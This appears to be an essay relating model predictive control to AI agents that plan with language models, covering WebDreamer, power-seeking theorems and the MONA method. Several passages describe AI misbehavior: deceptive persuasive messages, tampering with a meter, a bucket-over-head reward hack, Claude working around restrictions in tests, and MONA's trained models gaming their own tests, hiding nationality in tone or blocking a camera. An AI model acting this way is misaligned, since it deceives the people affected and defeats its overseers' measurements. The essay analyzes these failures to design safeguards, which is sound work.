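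Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would cause a disaster, but the model predicts it would do better than any safe plan. A search over 10 random plans has a 0.1% chance of including such a plan, and will choose one if it does. The chance rises to about 10% with 1,000 plans, 63% with 10,000 and more than 99.99% with 100,000, even though the model's accuracy stays the same. To keep the risk constant when searching 10 times as many plans, such plans would have to be a tenth as common.

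Even the last case might be tolerable in a system whose mistakes can be undone. The controller carries out the first step of the bad plan, measures a result it didn't forecast, and plans again. It loses a little time, and if the model learns from the result, the controller avoids that plan in future. MPC also limits the damage by keeping each step small. A refinery controller, for example, commits to about one minute of valve movement at a time. But some actions can't be divided like this. Sending a message, deleting a file or signing a contract takes full effect at once, so the first measurement comes too late to help.

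Several remedies reduce the number of overrated plans that reach the real world. BCOOLER penalizes plans on which its networks disagree, but this works only where the networks make different mistakes, and networks trained on the same data may share some. A system can also penalize plans that look unlike the training data, but this discourages unusual plans, which search is partly meant to find. The colder winter water in Google's data centers came from such a plan.

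An unfamiliar plan with an unusually good forecast may be a real discovery or the result of an error in the model, and a planner may be unable to distinguish the two. In the data center, trying the plan for an hour could settle the question, at the risk of wasting some electricity. If a trial could do permanent harm, someone has to judge the plan beforehand, using evidence that doesn't come from the model.

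## What the controller is able to change

Before a refinery's controller runs, engineers decide which settings it may change, and how far and how fast it may change them.

### A list of settings

Every manipulated variable has a maximum, a minimum and a largest permitted change per step. Qin and Badgwell found that all the products in their survey treat these as hard limits. The limits keep the simpler control loops beneath the controller within their working range and prevent large, sudden moves. One product, PFC, can also limit acceleration, which is useful for controlling moving machinery.

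If $u_t$ is the present setting and $\Delta$ the largest change per step, then after $n$ steps the setting must lie in the range

$$\max(u_{\min},\,u_t-n\Delta)\;\le\;u_{t+n}\;\le\;\min(u_{\max},\,u_t+n\Delta).$$

Suppose a valve is 50% open, with limits of 20% and 80% and a maximum change $\Delta$ of 2 points per minute. In five minutes the controller can move it anywhere from 40% to 60%, and it needs at least 15 minutes to reach either limit. This calculation doesn't use a model of the plant, so it holds even if every forecast is wrong. If operators need ten minutes to respond to an alarm, an engineer can choose $\Delta$ to give them that time.

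The software can enforce these limits without relying on the forecasts either. With a linear model, PFC computes its moves without limits, then clips any setting that is out of range. DMC-plus fixes such a setting at its limit and recalculates the others. Both shortcuts can miss the best permitted plan, but neither can send a setting outside its range. A controller can always find settings that meet sensible limits on its inputs, but a large disturbance can make limits on the outputs impossible to meet.

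Most of the settings the controller can change are targets for simpler control loops. A loop can't meet its target if its valve is already fully open or an operator has disabled the loop. In Google's data centers, the local control system can also reject an action.

The limits guarantee only that the controller takes permitted actions, which can still cause harm. A permitted valve position can spoil a batch, and Qin and Badgwell mention missile tracking as a possible use of predictive functional control (PFC).

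The controller outputs a row of numbers, each sent to a particular setting. None of these numbers recalibrates a thermometer, widens a limit, changes a weight in the objective or sends a message to an operator. People make those changes through other parts of the system.

A setting can still affect a sensor indirectly. If a fan blows cold air straight at a thermometer, running it faster lowers the reading without cooling the room much, and a controller whose model includes this effect will use it. But if an engineer moves the thermometer, the controller cannot move it back.

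The controller's moves also affect operators, who sometimes respond by narrowing its limits or turning it off. But its model forecasts temperatures and flows, not operators' reactions, so the search can't choose a move for its effect on them. A predictor trained on human writing can forecast how people will react, which removes this protection even if the system's available actions stay the same.

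### Size and kind

The largest controller in the industry survey ran an olefins plant and had 283 inputs. If each input could take only 100 positions, the controller would have $100^{283}=10^{566}$ options. That is more than the number of 100-token texts, each about a short paragraph long, that a language model can write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), it can write $10^{500}$ of them. But every option the controller has is a set of 283 plant settings, while the texts include a request for a bank transfer, a working program and a false report that a pump has failed.

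Adding inputs makes the search harder and creates more of the ill-conditioned combinations described earlier. Partly for this reason, control vendors disagree about how large a controller should be. AspenTech prefers one controller for a whole problem where possible, while others divide the plant into smaller parts. Either way, the controllers have the same kinds of effect. An engineer can check what each of 283 inputs is connected to, but nobody can review every paragraph an AI system could write this way. A paragraph's effect also depends on who reads it or which computer runs it.

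Google's cooling software searched billions of combinations, but only of cooling settings, and its designers had narrowed the range of each setting. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) sets no such limits for language models that act, and counts any discrete operation as an action.

### WebDreamer

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe WebDreamer, a program that carries out tasks on websites by running MPC's loop around a language model. They name MPC as the template. Earlier programs used tree search, which meant trying an action, looking at the resulting page, and going back if it didn't help. On a live website, going back doesn't cancel an order or delete a new account, so WebDreamer has a language model forecast an action's result before taking it.

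At each step it does the following:

1. A language model receives the user's request and a screenshot of the page and proposes several actions.
2. A second prompt has the model remove actions that are unlikely to help.
3. For each remaining action, the model describes in words how the page would change.
4. The model scores each forecast 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 otherwise. The program averages the scores over several forecasts.
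5. The program carries out the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and starts again.

In the paper's notation, where $o_t$ is the current page and $A'_t$ the set of remaining candidates, the choice is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a\in A'_t}\;\text{score}\big(\text{sim}(o_t,a)\big).$$

In one example, the candidate actions were clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. Clicking "Electronics" had the highest score, 0.8.

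Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a program that acted without forecasts. Where possible, they also compared it with tree search. The table shows the share of tasks each completed using GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Test | Tasks | No forecasts | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private copies of three websites | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Live websites (Online-Mind2Web) | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not feasible |
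| Live websites (Mind2Web-Live) | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not feasible |

The gains are 14, 11 and 5 extra tasks, so chance could explain part of them, especially the last. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so the success rates are out of date. Tree search did best on the private copies because the researchers could reset them after each attempt, but it took about four times as long as WebDreamer.

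Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the forecasts and had the model score the candidate actions directly. With GPT-4o's forecasts, the right action scored at least as high as every wrong one on 81% of pages in a separate test of 141 web pages. This was true of every page in a task for only 52% of tasks. Forecasting two or three actions ahead worked less well than forecasting one, because the model generated clicks on things that weren't on the page it had forecast.

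The researchers also trained a smaller forecaster, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million interactions that a program gathered by browsing websites semi-randomly, which is close to a plant test for the web. This training raised the smaller model's success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 31% to 35%. But 84% of the interactions were clicks, and the typing the paper describes was for searches, so the data contain little about what happens when an agent writes to a person.

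WebDreamer has 12 commands, including click, scroll and close a tab, and BCOOLER, the cooling controller, had 12 settings. WebDreamer's action space is open-ended, though, because its "type" command accepts any text and its "goto" command accepts any web address. Its score measures progress on the user's task, and its loop has no separate limits on side effects.

WebDreamer's behavior stays ordinary mainly because of step 1. The search compares only the few actions that the language model proposes, and for a shopping task those are nearly always clicks and searches. This is a real protection, but unlike a valve's limits, it depends on what a model tends to propose. Sampling many more proposals, or training the model to make proposals that score well, weakens it.

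Later systems use the same loop with different lists of actions. *R-WoM* (2025) applies it to agents that operate a computer, using retrieved information to forecast several steps for each candidate action. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system that plans with MPC, combining a language model's predictions with symbolic rules. The system had the highest reported success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated environment.

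The planner in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) receives a complete list of permitted actions at every step and picks a few to simulate. Its action space is closed, like a refinery's, but only because the environment supplies the list. With five candidates, the planner needs seven language model calls per step instead of one. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that access to forecasts does not guarantee better choices.

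### Effects that no valve has

Suppose a company uses an argmax loop to write renewal notices and scores each draft by the forecast share of customers who renew. A predictor trained on human writing has learned how readers respond to deadlines, flattery and false claims. Even if the forecasts are accurate, the loop will send a false warning about rising prices if that draft has the best forecast, unless the score penalizes false claims or a limit forbids them.

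An open-ended action can also change the measurement. Let $y$ be a building's true power use and $s$ the error of its meter, so that the meter reads $y+s$. A controller that only sets fans can lower the reading only by lowering $y$, apart from unusual cases like the badly placed thermometer. An agent that can also edit the meter's configuration can change $s$. If the best fan settings save 10 kilowatts and a configuration change lowers the reading by 50 kilowatts, a loop that minimizes the forecast reading will change the configuration.

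A better model or more feedback doesn't correct this. A more accurate predictor forecasts the effect on the reading more reliably, and the next measurement matches the forecast. The designer would prefer a predictor of true power use, but the predictor has to learn from past readings. Those readings equaled true power use as long as nobody had tampered with the meter, so the designer can't tell from the data which of the two the predictor has learned to forecast.

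*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a toy example from 2017 in which an agent was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. An agent that could only open and close a water valve would have had to water the tomatoes to earn the reward. A second measurement can expose this kind of trick if the agent can't tamper with it, just as laboratory samples can expose a drifting thermometer.

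Some actions start processes that continue on their own. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model forecasts the outcomes of proposed AI experiments. The system runs a few of the top-rated experiments and adds their results to the records the model uses for its next forecasts. But a program that an agent launches may never finish or return results, and it may itself be another agent.

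The receding horizon works less well for an AI system whose actions include sending emails and starting programs. MPC can replace its plan every minute because a new valve setting overwrites the old one, but a second email doesn't unsend the first, and starting a new program doesn't stop the one before it.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a contest entry on building AI systems that accept correction, argues that a strong optimizer with enough freedom is virtually guaranteed to find something strange. WebDreamer is weak evidence either way, because it compares a handful of mostly ordinary candidates. The claim is more plausible for a search that covers many unusual actions and scores them by a measurement those actions can change. The argument doesn't justify "virtually guaranteed", because the result also depends on how often a strange action outscores the best ordinary one.

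### What the power-seeking theorems assume

A well-known argument holds that capable AI systems will tend to acquire power because power helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, for settings with a finite number of states and actions. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally for some reward function, which assigns a value to each state. The main condition is that the futures available after one action must include a copy of those available after another.

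In a small example, an agent can go left to final state A, or go right and choose between final states B and C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. A has the highest reward in two of them and B or C in the other four, so going right is optimal twice as often as going left. If A means being shut down and B and C are two ways of staying in operation, most of these reward functions favor staying in operation.

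A valve controller lacks these options. Being shut down isn't a state in its model, and none of its settings makes a shutdown more or less likely in the forecast. Its ordinary moves also lead to nearly the same futures, because it can usually reverse them. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average, over many reward functions, of the best future reward obtainable from it. They prove that if an agent can go from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, their power differs by at most

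$$(c-b)(1-\gamma),$$

where rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, and $\gamma$ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. Not everything in a plant is reversible, of course. A ruined catalyst stays ruined.

Industrial controllers do keep some options open, but only in the sense of leaving room for valves to move further. According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers typically include valve positions among the controlled variables and hold them within a range so that the lower-level control loops can always respond.

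An agent that can write text and call tools may have options of the kind the theorem covers, such as obtaining money, passwords or more computers. The theorem's other assumptions are still doubtful for such an agent. Trained systems don't act optimally, although Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behavior. A result about most reward functions also doesn't establish what happens under the one developers choose.

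Thorstad argues that such theorems are far from enough to predict catastrophe. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This argument is weak for a bare argmax loop, which has no values beyond its score. It is stronger when a language model does the scoring, since the model may give a harmful plan a low score. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a refusal in conversation doesn't show how the same model would score thousands of less obviously harmful plans.

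### Restoring a short list with permissions

A designer can give the predictor fewer tools. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes a conventional program that calls the predictor only for tasks the program can't do itself, converts each answer into a fixed format and checks it. According to the essay, this works as long as the predictor isn't strongly adversarial.

For some jobs, restricting the model's output solves the problem completely. Suppose a language model chooses the water temperature for a chiller. The surrounding program accepts one number between 40 and 52 °F, limits how fast it can change, and discards everything else. Whatever the model has learned about persuasion or computer networks, it can only change the chiller setting, so the same guarantees hold as in MPC. The restriction doesn't make the model any less useful for this job, because the job needs only a number.

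Tasks that require writing text are harder to restrict. Permission to send email can specify the recipients and the number of messages per day, much like the limits on a valve's range and rate. A spending cap similarly limits losses. But none of these limits controls how a message affects its reader. A filter that judges the content has to predict that effect, and the prediction can be wrong.

A permission may also allow more than its name suggests. An agent with permission to "read web pages" can change a record on some sites just by opening an address. An engineer can trace the pipe from a valve to see what it affects, but the owner of a web agent doesn't know what every link on the internet does.

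The software also has to enforce the restriction, because an instruction to stay within limits is only another input to the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions in which its model Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which makes those actions unavailable to the model.

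The limits on what a system can change depend on correct setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests that were meant to run offline but had internet access because of a misconfiguration. A refinery can have a wiring mistake too, but its controller searches only the settings in its model, so it won't discover an extra connection and use it in its plans.

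Narrow permissions also become more limiting as the job gets broader. Without the "type" and "goto" actions, WebDreamer couldn't search a shop or open a site that the current page doesn't link to. Developers therefore have a reason to widen permissions, as Google planned to do for its cooling software.

A designer can compromise by letting the agent read and draft freely but requiring a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. The operators of Google's first cooling system found a similar arrangement too much effort. Another problem is that if the agent also writes the explanation the approver reads, and its score depends on getting approval, the loop is searching for persuasive explanations as well as good plans. The designer can reduce this risk by showing the approver the exact action and having someone other than the agent describe its likely effects.

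## How far ahead the controller looks

What a controller can plan for also depends on how far into the future it forecasts. BCOOLER, the cooling controller, looked 15 minutes ahead. Such a short prediction horizon may make a controller safer, since a system that compares outcomes over 15 minutes seems to gain nothing by preparing for next year. Whether it does depends on how quickly the effects of the controller's actions settle, and on any value or constraint the designers place on the final state of each forecast.

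### Horizons and settling times

Controllers look from seconds to about a day ahead. Those that steer cars typically look a few seconds ahead. Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers* describes a simulated oil fractionator, a column that separates heavier from lighter products, whose controller looks 28 minutes ahead in seven four-minute steps. The modeled responses in a refinery controller last from half an hour to two hours, at one coefficient per minute. Controllers that heat buildings often plan about a day ahead, because walls store heat and the weather changes.

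According to Qin and Badgwell, process engineers generally make the horizon long enough to capture the steady-state effects of every move in the plan. If a plan makes moves over the next 10 minutes and the plant takes 60 minutes to settle after each one, it will have settled from the last move within 70 minutes. Forecasting a whole week would only repeat the final value, so a horizon of little more than an hour can capture the plan's full effect.

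In many plants, the effect of an action shrinks to a fraction $\rho$ of its size at each step, so the share of the total effect that comes after the first $N$ steps is $\rho^N$. A forecast must span 44 steps to cover 99% of the effect when $\rho=0.9$, and 459 steps when $\rho=0.99$. When $\rho=1$, as in a tank that keeps whatever flows in, no finite horizon covers the whole effect.

A horizon that ends too early can do more damage than a poor model. In one of Nikolaou's examples, raising an input by 1 and holding it there changes the output by 0 after one step, by −1 after two, and by +1 from the third step on. A controller that looked only two steps ahead would lower the input to raise the output, and the output would settle lower. Its model is perfect, but the short forecast gives the effect the wrong sign, which feedback can't correct. Nikolaou simulated this plant with a horizon of three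 steps, and the output swung ever more widely even when he increased the penalty on moves. He notes that a longer horizon might easily have fixed this, but he instead used a larger penalty and required the last input in the plan to be the one that would hold the output at its target.

The fractionator had a similar problem, because its forecast covered only 28 minutes and some effects take up to 28 minutes to begin. Without a requirement on the end of the plan, the simulated column was unstable. Adding the requirement stabilized it only after the designers also made the penalties on moves more than 150 times as large.

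Lengthening the horizon usually helps, but *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) points out that it can make a stable loop unstable.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs $20/5=4$ seconds and $20^2/(2\times5)=40$ meters to stop. Its controller looks 2 seconds ahead and is designed to maintain speed. The only safety rule is that the car may not hit the wall in the forecast.

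In 2 seconds at 20 m/s the car covers 40 meters, so the rule has no effect until the wall is less than 40 meters away. By then it is too late to stop. The controller also brakes too gently. At speed $v$ and distance $d$, constant braking at a rate $a$ takes the car $2v-2a$ meters in 2 seconds, so the gentlest braking that satisfies the rule is

$$a=v-\frac{d}{2}.$$

At 38 meters this is 1 m/s², a fifth of the brakes' maximum. If the controller keeps re-solving and always brakes as gently as the rule allows, it reaches full braking about 26 meters from the wall, still moving at about 18 m/s. Every plan it acted on until then satisfied its hard constraint, but from there no plan can, and the car hits the wall at about 8 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

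An engineer can repair this without lengthening the horizon, by requiring that the last forecast state leave room to stop:

$$\frac{v_N^2}{2\times5}\le d_N .$$

Once the car is within 80 meters, every plan must now include some braking, because keeping its speed for 2 seconds would leave it less than 40 meters. A permitted plan still exists at 40 meters. Braking fully for 2 seconds takes the car 30 meters and slows it to 10 m/s, and it then needs exactly the remaining 10 meters to stop.

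If a permitted plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, since the car can follow the rest of the old plan and then brake fully. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. Grüne explains that they usually ensure it by choosing a terminal set that is viable, meaning that from every state in the set some permitted action (full braking, for the car) keeps the plant in the set.

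A horizon slightly longer than 4 seconds would also have worked at this speed, but at 30 m/s the car needs 6 seconds to stop. The terminal constraint works at any speed with the same 2-second forecast. It saves computation, but the controller's model must still include the wall 80 meters ahead and how quickly the brakes can slow the car. On a wet road that allowed only 3 m/s², the car would need 67 meters to stop from 20 m/s.

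### The proof that the cost falls

Terminal conditions are also used in the standard proof that MPC brings a plant to its target. Grüne writes that Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues were probably the first to develop the conditions for this proof systematically, in *Constrained model predictive control* (2000).

In the notation of the standard problem, let the stage cost $\ell$ be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and let the terminal cost $V_f$ never be negative. From every state $x$ in the terminal set $X_f$, there must be a safe action $u_f$ that obeys the limits, keeps the plant in $X_f$ and satisfies

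$$\ell(x,u_f)+V_f\big(f(x,u_f)\big)\le V_f(x).$$

In words, the terminal cost must be high enough to pay for one more step plus the terminal cost of the state that follows. The proof then shifts the old plan by one step:

1. From state $x$, the controller finds the best plan $u_0^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$, which ends at a state $x_N^*$ in $X_f$ and has cost $V_N(x)$.
2. It applies $u_0^*$, and the plant moves to $x_1^*$ as forecast.
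3. Drop $u_0^*$ from the old plan and append the safe action $u_f$ at the end. The result is a permitted plan from $x_1^*$.
4. Compared with the old plan, this one saves $\ell(x,u_0^*)$. At the other end it replaces $V_f(x_N^*)$ with $\ell(x_N^*,u_f)+V_f(f(x_N^*,u_f))$, which by the condition above is no larger.
5. The best plan from $x_1^*$ costs no more than this one, so

$$V_N(x_1^*)\le V_N(x)-\ell(x,u_0^*).$$

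The optimal cost therefore falls at every step by at least that step's stage cost. It can't fall below zero, so the stage costs must shrink toward zero, and the plant approaches its target.

The tank from the first example illustrates this. Suppose the horizon is three steps and the excess must be zero at the end. From an excess of 3, the best plan drains 1 unit at each step, for a total penalty of $9+4+1=14$. After one step, the shifted plan drains 1 unit twice and then holds, for a total of $4+1+0=5$. The total has fallen by 9, the penalty for the first step.

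This argument works for any permitted plan that scores at least as well as the shifted one on the controller's objective, even if it isn't the best plan. Nikolaou mentions algorithms that use this to guarantee stability with plans that are feasible but not necessarily optimal. In principle, an AI planner that samples plans at random could do the same by always keeping the shifted old plan among its candidates. It would need a safe final action to append, though, and the proof also assumes a perfect model, no disturbances and a fully measured state.

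A terminal constraint can leave the controller with no solution. If the tank's excess is 4, for example, no three-step plan can reach the target. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) explains that a terminal constraint generally shrinks the set of starting states the controller can handle, and that enlarging the set again typically takes a long horizon.

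A badly chosen terminal constraint can also force drastic actions. Nikolaou takes an example from Rawlings in which the state shrinks rapidly by itself, from 0.1 to about 0.01 and then to about 0.0001. Doing nothing incurs a total penalty of about 0.01. But the state never reaches exactly zero without a large push, so a controller whose plan must end at exactly zero pushes at once, incurring a penalty of 1, and a longer horizon doesn't help.

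#### Doing without terminal conditions

Most industrial controllers ran without formal terminal conditions, though some used a close substitute. DMC-plus, for example, penalizes any difference between the last input in the plan and its steady-state target. Qin and Badgwell explain that this penalty works approximately like a terminal constraint if it is large enough and the plant is stable.

Theory later caught up with controllers that have no terminal conditions and rely on a long horizon. Without them, the optimal cost may fall by less than the full stage cost, but it is enough if it falls by some fixed fraction $\alpha$ of it. Grüne gives a formula for $\alpha$ based on how much the best plan costs compared with the cheapest possible present step. Suppose this ratio is at most $\gamma$, whatever the state and the length of the plan. The formula then guarantees stability once

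$$\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\Big)^{N-1}>\gamma .$$

The guarantee requires a horizon of three steps for $\gamma=2$, 23 for $\gamma=10$ and 460 for $\gamma=100$. The required horizon can become very long when the benefits of acting come slowly compared with the costs. These lengths are sufficient, but a shorter horizon may also work. *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost* (2021) describes such bounds as often too conservative for practical use.

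*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar guarantee by extending the plan and multiplying the costs in the extension by a large weight. The weighted extension acts as a terminal cost, so the designer doesn't need to create one separately. A larger weight makes the guarantee cover more starting states, up to every state from which the plant can get close to its target within the unweighted part of the plan.

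### A short search with a stored value

A terminal cost can estimate the cost of everything after the horizon. If that estimate were exact, looking one step ahead would be enough to choose the best action. Bertsekas builds his joint account of MPC and AlphaZero on this fact. AlphaZero uses a neural network, trained through self-play, to estimate what follows its search. The network can also choose moves without search, but AlphaZero plays much better when it searches ahead.

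Bertsekas explains this improvement by comparing the search with Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent line and usually gets close within a few steps. The equation here is Bellman's, in which the value of each state equals the lowest possible sum of the next step's cost and the value of the state that follows. Looking one step ahead with a stored estimate $\tilde J$ of these values amounts to one Newton step from $\tilde J$. If $\tilde J$ is reasonably close to the true values, the resulting controller's cost is much closer to optimal than $\tilde J$ was.

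For example, suppose the plant's state is a single number that changes by $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$, and each step costs $x_k^2+u_k^2$, forever. The lowest possible total cost from state $x$ is $1.618x^2$. Let the stored estimate of this total be $\tilde K x^2$. The table shows the true long-run cost of using a controller with that estimate, as a multiple of $x^2$.

| Stored estimate $\tilde K$ | Looking one step ahead | Looking two steps ahead |
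|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 1.667 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 1.619 |
| 5 | 1.743 | 1.621 |

An estimate that is 38% too low makes the controller only 3% worse than the best one, and an estimate that is three times too high makes it 8% worse. With no stored value, the one-step controller never acts, because an action carries an immediate penalty and its benefits come after the horizon. Looking one step further ahead fixes this.

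Rollout is another way to get a stored value. The program simulates what would happen if a known, simpler policy took over at the end of the search. Bertsekas shows that if this policy keeps the plant's total cost finite, a controller that uses it for rollout also does, however short the search. TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, used rollout to make up for searching only one or two moves ahead.

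These results assume that the costs are correct and the model is accurate. The improvement in the table also comes from an estimate with the same simple error in every state. A neural network may be accurate in most states but badly wrong in a few, and a search can favor those few, just as it favors errors in a model.

The main consequence for safety is that a short horizon doesn't limit a system to short-run aims. A chess program that looks one move ahead still plays to win the game if its stored values estimate the chance of winning. A refinery controller that looks an hour ahead works toward a production plan that the layers above it have computed. So if we know that an AI agent plans only a few steps ahead, we can infer little about its aims until we also examine its stored values and the source of its targets. A trained network's estimate of long-run value is much harder to inspect than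 a refinery's targets, which engineers can read as a short list of temperatures and flows.

### MONA: a short horizon with human foresight

In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training AI agents with a short horizon and having people judge the long-term effects of the agents' actions. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

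Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that come later, so it can teach an agent to set up such a trick. MONA trains the agent to choose

$$a_i=\arg\max_a\;\big[\,r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\,\big],$$

where $s_i$ is the present situation, $r^I$ the immediate reward and $r^A$ the approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Approval takes the place of MPC's terminal cost. The agent can still learn long plans, but training only reinforces steps whose usefulness the overseer can foresee. For this to work, the approval must not depend on what the action actually led to.

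#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it, and the researchers scored the program on those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good tests it never saw.

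In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model encoded the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

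The third experiment used a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move, so pushing in the second box raised its score if that took at most 99 extra moves. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, and those with a one-step horizon did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

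The researchers built these tasks to contain a trick the system could exploit, and the two tasks with language models had only two steps. In the programming task, they told the model that it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. In one run of the loan task, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results were much the same. The shorter horizon, rather than the penalty, therefore probably explains most of the difference.

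#### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tried automating approval in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the resulting reward became the approval for the rewriting step. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the fixed copy through the tone of its summary.

This is the rollout that Bertsekas describes. In his setting it reliably improves a controller because he assumes the costs are correct. In the loan task, the reward wrongly favored decisions based on nationality, and rollout carried that error back to the first step. Approval based on a person's judgment prevents this, but only if the person isn't simply predicting the same faulty reward. A prediction market that pays out according to the loan score could bring the problem back.

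#### What MONA gives up

The method doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. An agent can also gain by misleading the overseer who gives approval. The designers therefore have to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one accurately and none can do unacceptable damage on its own. This may not be possible for an action that takes full effect at once.

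MONA also lowers performance when the best plan is one that no overseer would have approved. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA in early 2025, both because of this loss and because they thought agents were then too weak to need it. They recommended better monitoring first.

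Unlike MPC, MONA applies its short horizon only during training. Putting a MONA-trained model inside a planner that searches many steps ahead for high reward would bring back the incentive the training left out. The model could also have learned from its other training to pursue distant goals, which MONA doesn't undo.

### Settling times in society

A refinery engineer can measure how long the plant takes to settle by moving a valve and waiting. Most actions in society have no such test. A bank learns whether a loan was sound when the borrower repays or defaults, which may take years, and by then a recession or an illness may have mattered more to the outcome than the bank's decision.

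Some social actions do have something like a settling time. The effects of a shop's order are nearly over when the return period ends, and a lease has a fixed term. Other effects accumulate, like liquid in a tank. Information remains public after it is published, and a company that has misled its customers may not get their trust back. Still other effects grow over time. If a false rumor reaches 5% more people each week, its audience after a year is almost 13 times the original, and a forecast horizon of one month, or even a few weeks more, misses most of the damage.

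The braking example suggests a different approach, requiring every plan to end in a state from which someone can still stop or recover. A company that installs new software can keep the old version ready until it has measured how the new one performs. An agent that signs contracts could be limited to those with a cancellation clause and required to keep enough money in reserve to pay the cancellation fees. Like leaving the car room to stop, these rules don't require a forecast of everything that happens later.

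A rule that every plan must end with a safe action is harder for an AI agent to meet, because "do nothing" may not be safe. A car that has stopped stays where it is, but an agent that stops in the middle of moving a company's records may leave them split between two systems, and the programs it has started keep running. The designer has to work out, for each kind of task, how to stop safely and how much time and money that takes. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, leave no safe way to end the plan. The agent has to leave such an action out or ask a person to judge its long-run effects before taking it.

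## Which limits hold, and under what assumptions

A predictive controller can always obey limits on its own actions. Whether it can obey limits on the results, including a requirement that every plan end in a recoverable state, depends on its forecasts and on what it can still change.

### Why output limits are mostly soft

Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 degrees, and full cooling lowers its temperature by 2 degrees a minute. If a batch of hot feed raises the temperature to 105, every possible plan breaks the limit for the next two minutes. With a hard limit, the optimizer finds no permitted plan, even though the reactor needs full cooling.

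Engineers avoid this by softening the limit. They replace $y\le100$ with

$$y\le 100+s,\qquad s\ge 0,$$

and add a penalty on the excess $s$ to the cost. A plan then always exists, and with a heavy enough penalty the best one cools the reactor as fast as possible. Qin and Badgwell found that every product but one used soft output limits when planning its moves. The exception, DMC-plus, gets a similar effect by sharply raising a variable's weight when the forecast shows it crossing its limit. Three products also offered hard output limits as an option.

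Whether a soft limit holds depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose each extra degree earns 4 units of profit and the penalty is $10s^2$, where $s$ is the number of degrees above the 100-degree limit. The controller gains by exceeding the limit until the added penalty equals the added profit, at $20s=4$, so it runs at 100.2 degrees all the time. Qin and Badgwell count this as a drawback of soft limits, since the controller breaks all of them to some extent.

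With a penalty of $ws$, proportional to the excess, the controller stays at 100 whenever it can if $w$ is above 4. If $w$ is below 4, every further degree over the limit is profitable, so the controller keeps going until some other limit stops it. The engineer therefore has to know the most that breaking the limit could earn. In a refinery, prices and flow rates cap that amount, but with an AI system that scores open-ended plans, it may be that nobody knows how high a forbidden plan can score.

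#### When a hard limit makes things worse

A hard output limit can also cause problems even when permitted plans exist, because in some plants the output first moves the wrong way. In a steam boiler, adding cold water collapses steam bubbles, so the water level falls before it rises.

Suppose the next output is

$$y_{k+1}=d-u_k+3u_{k-1},$$

where $d$ is a steady disturbance. Raising $u$ by 1 lowers the output by 1 at first but raises it by 2 in the end. Let the disturbance be 2, the previous action 0 and the target 0. The right response is to set $u$ to −1 and leave it there. The output rises from 2 to 3 for one step and then settles at 0.

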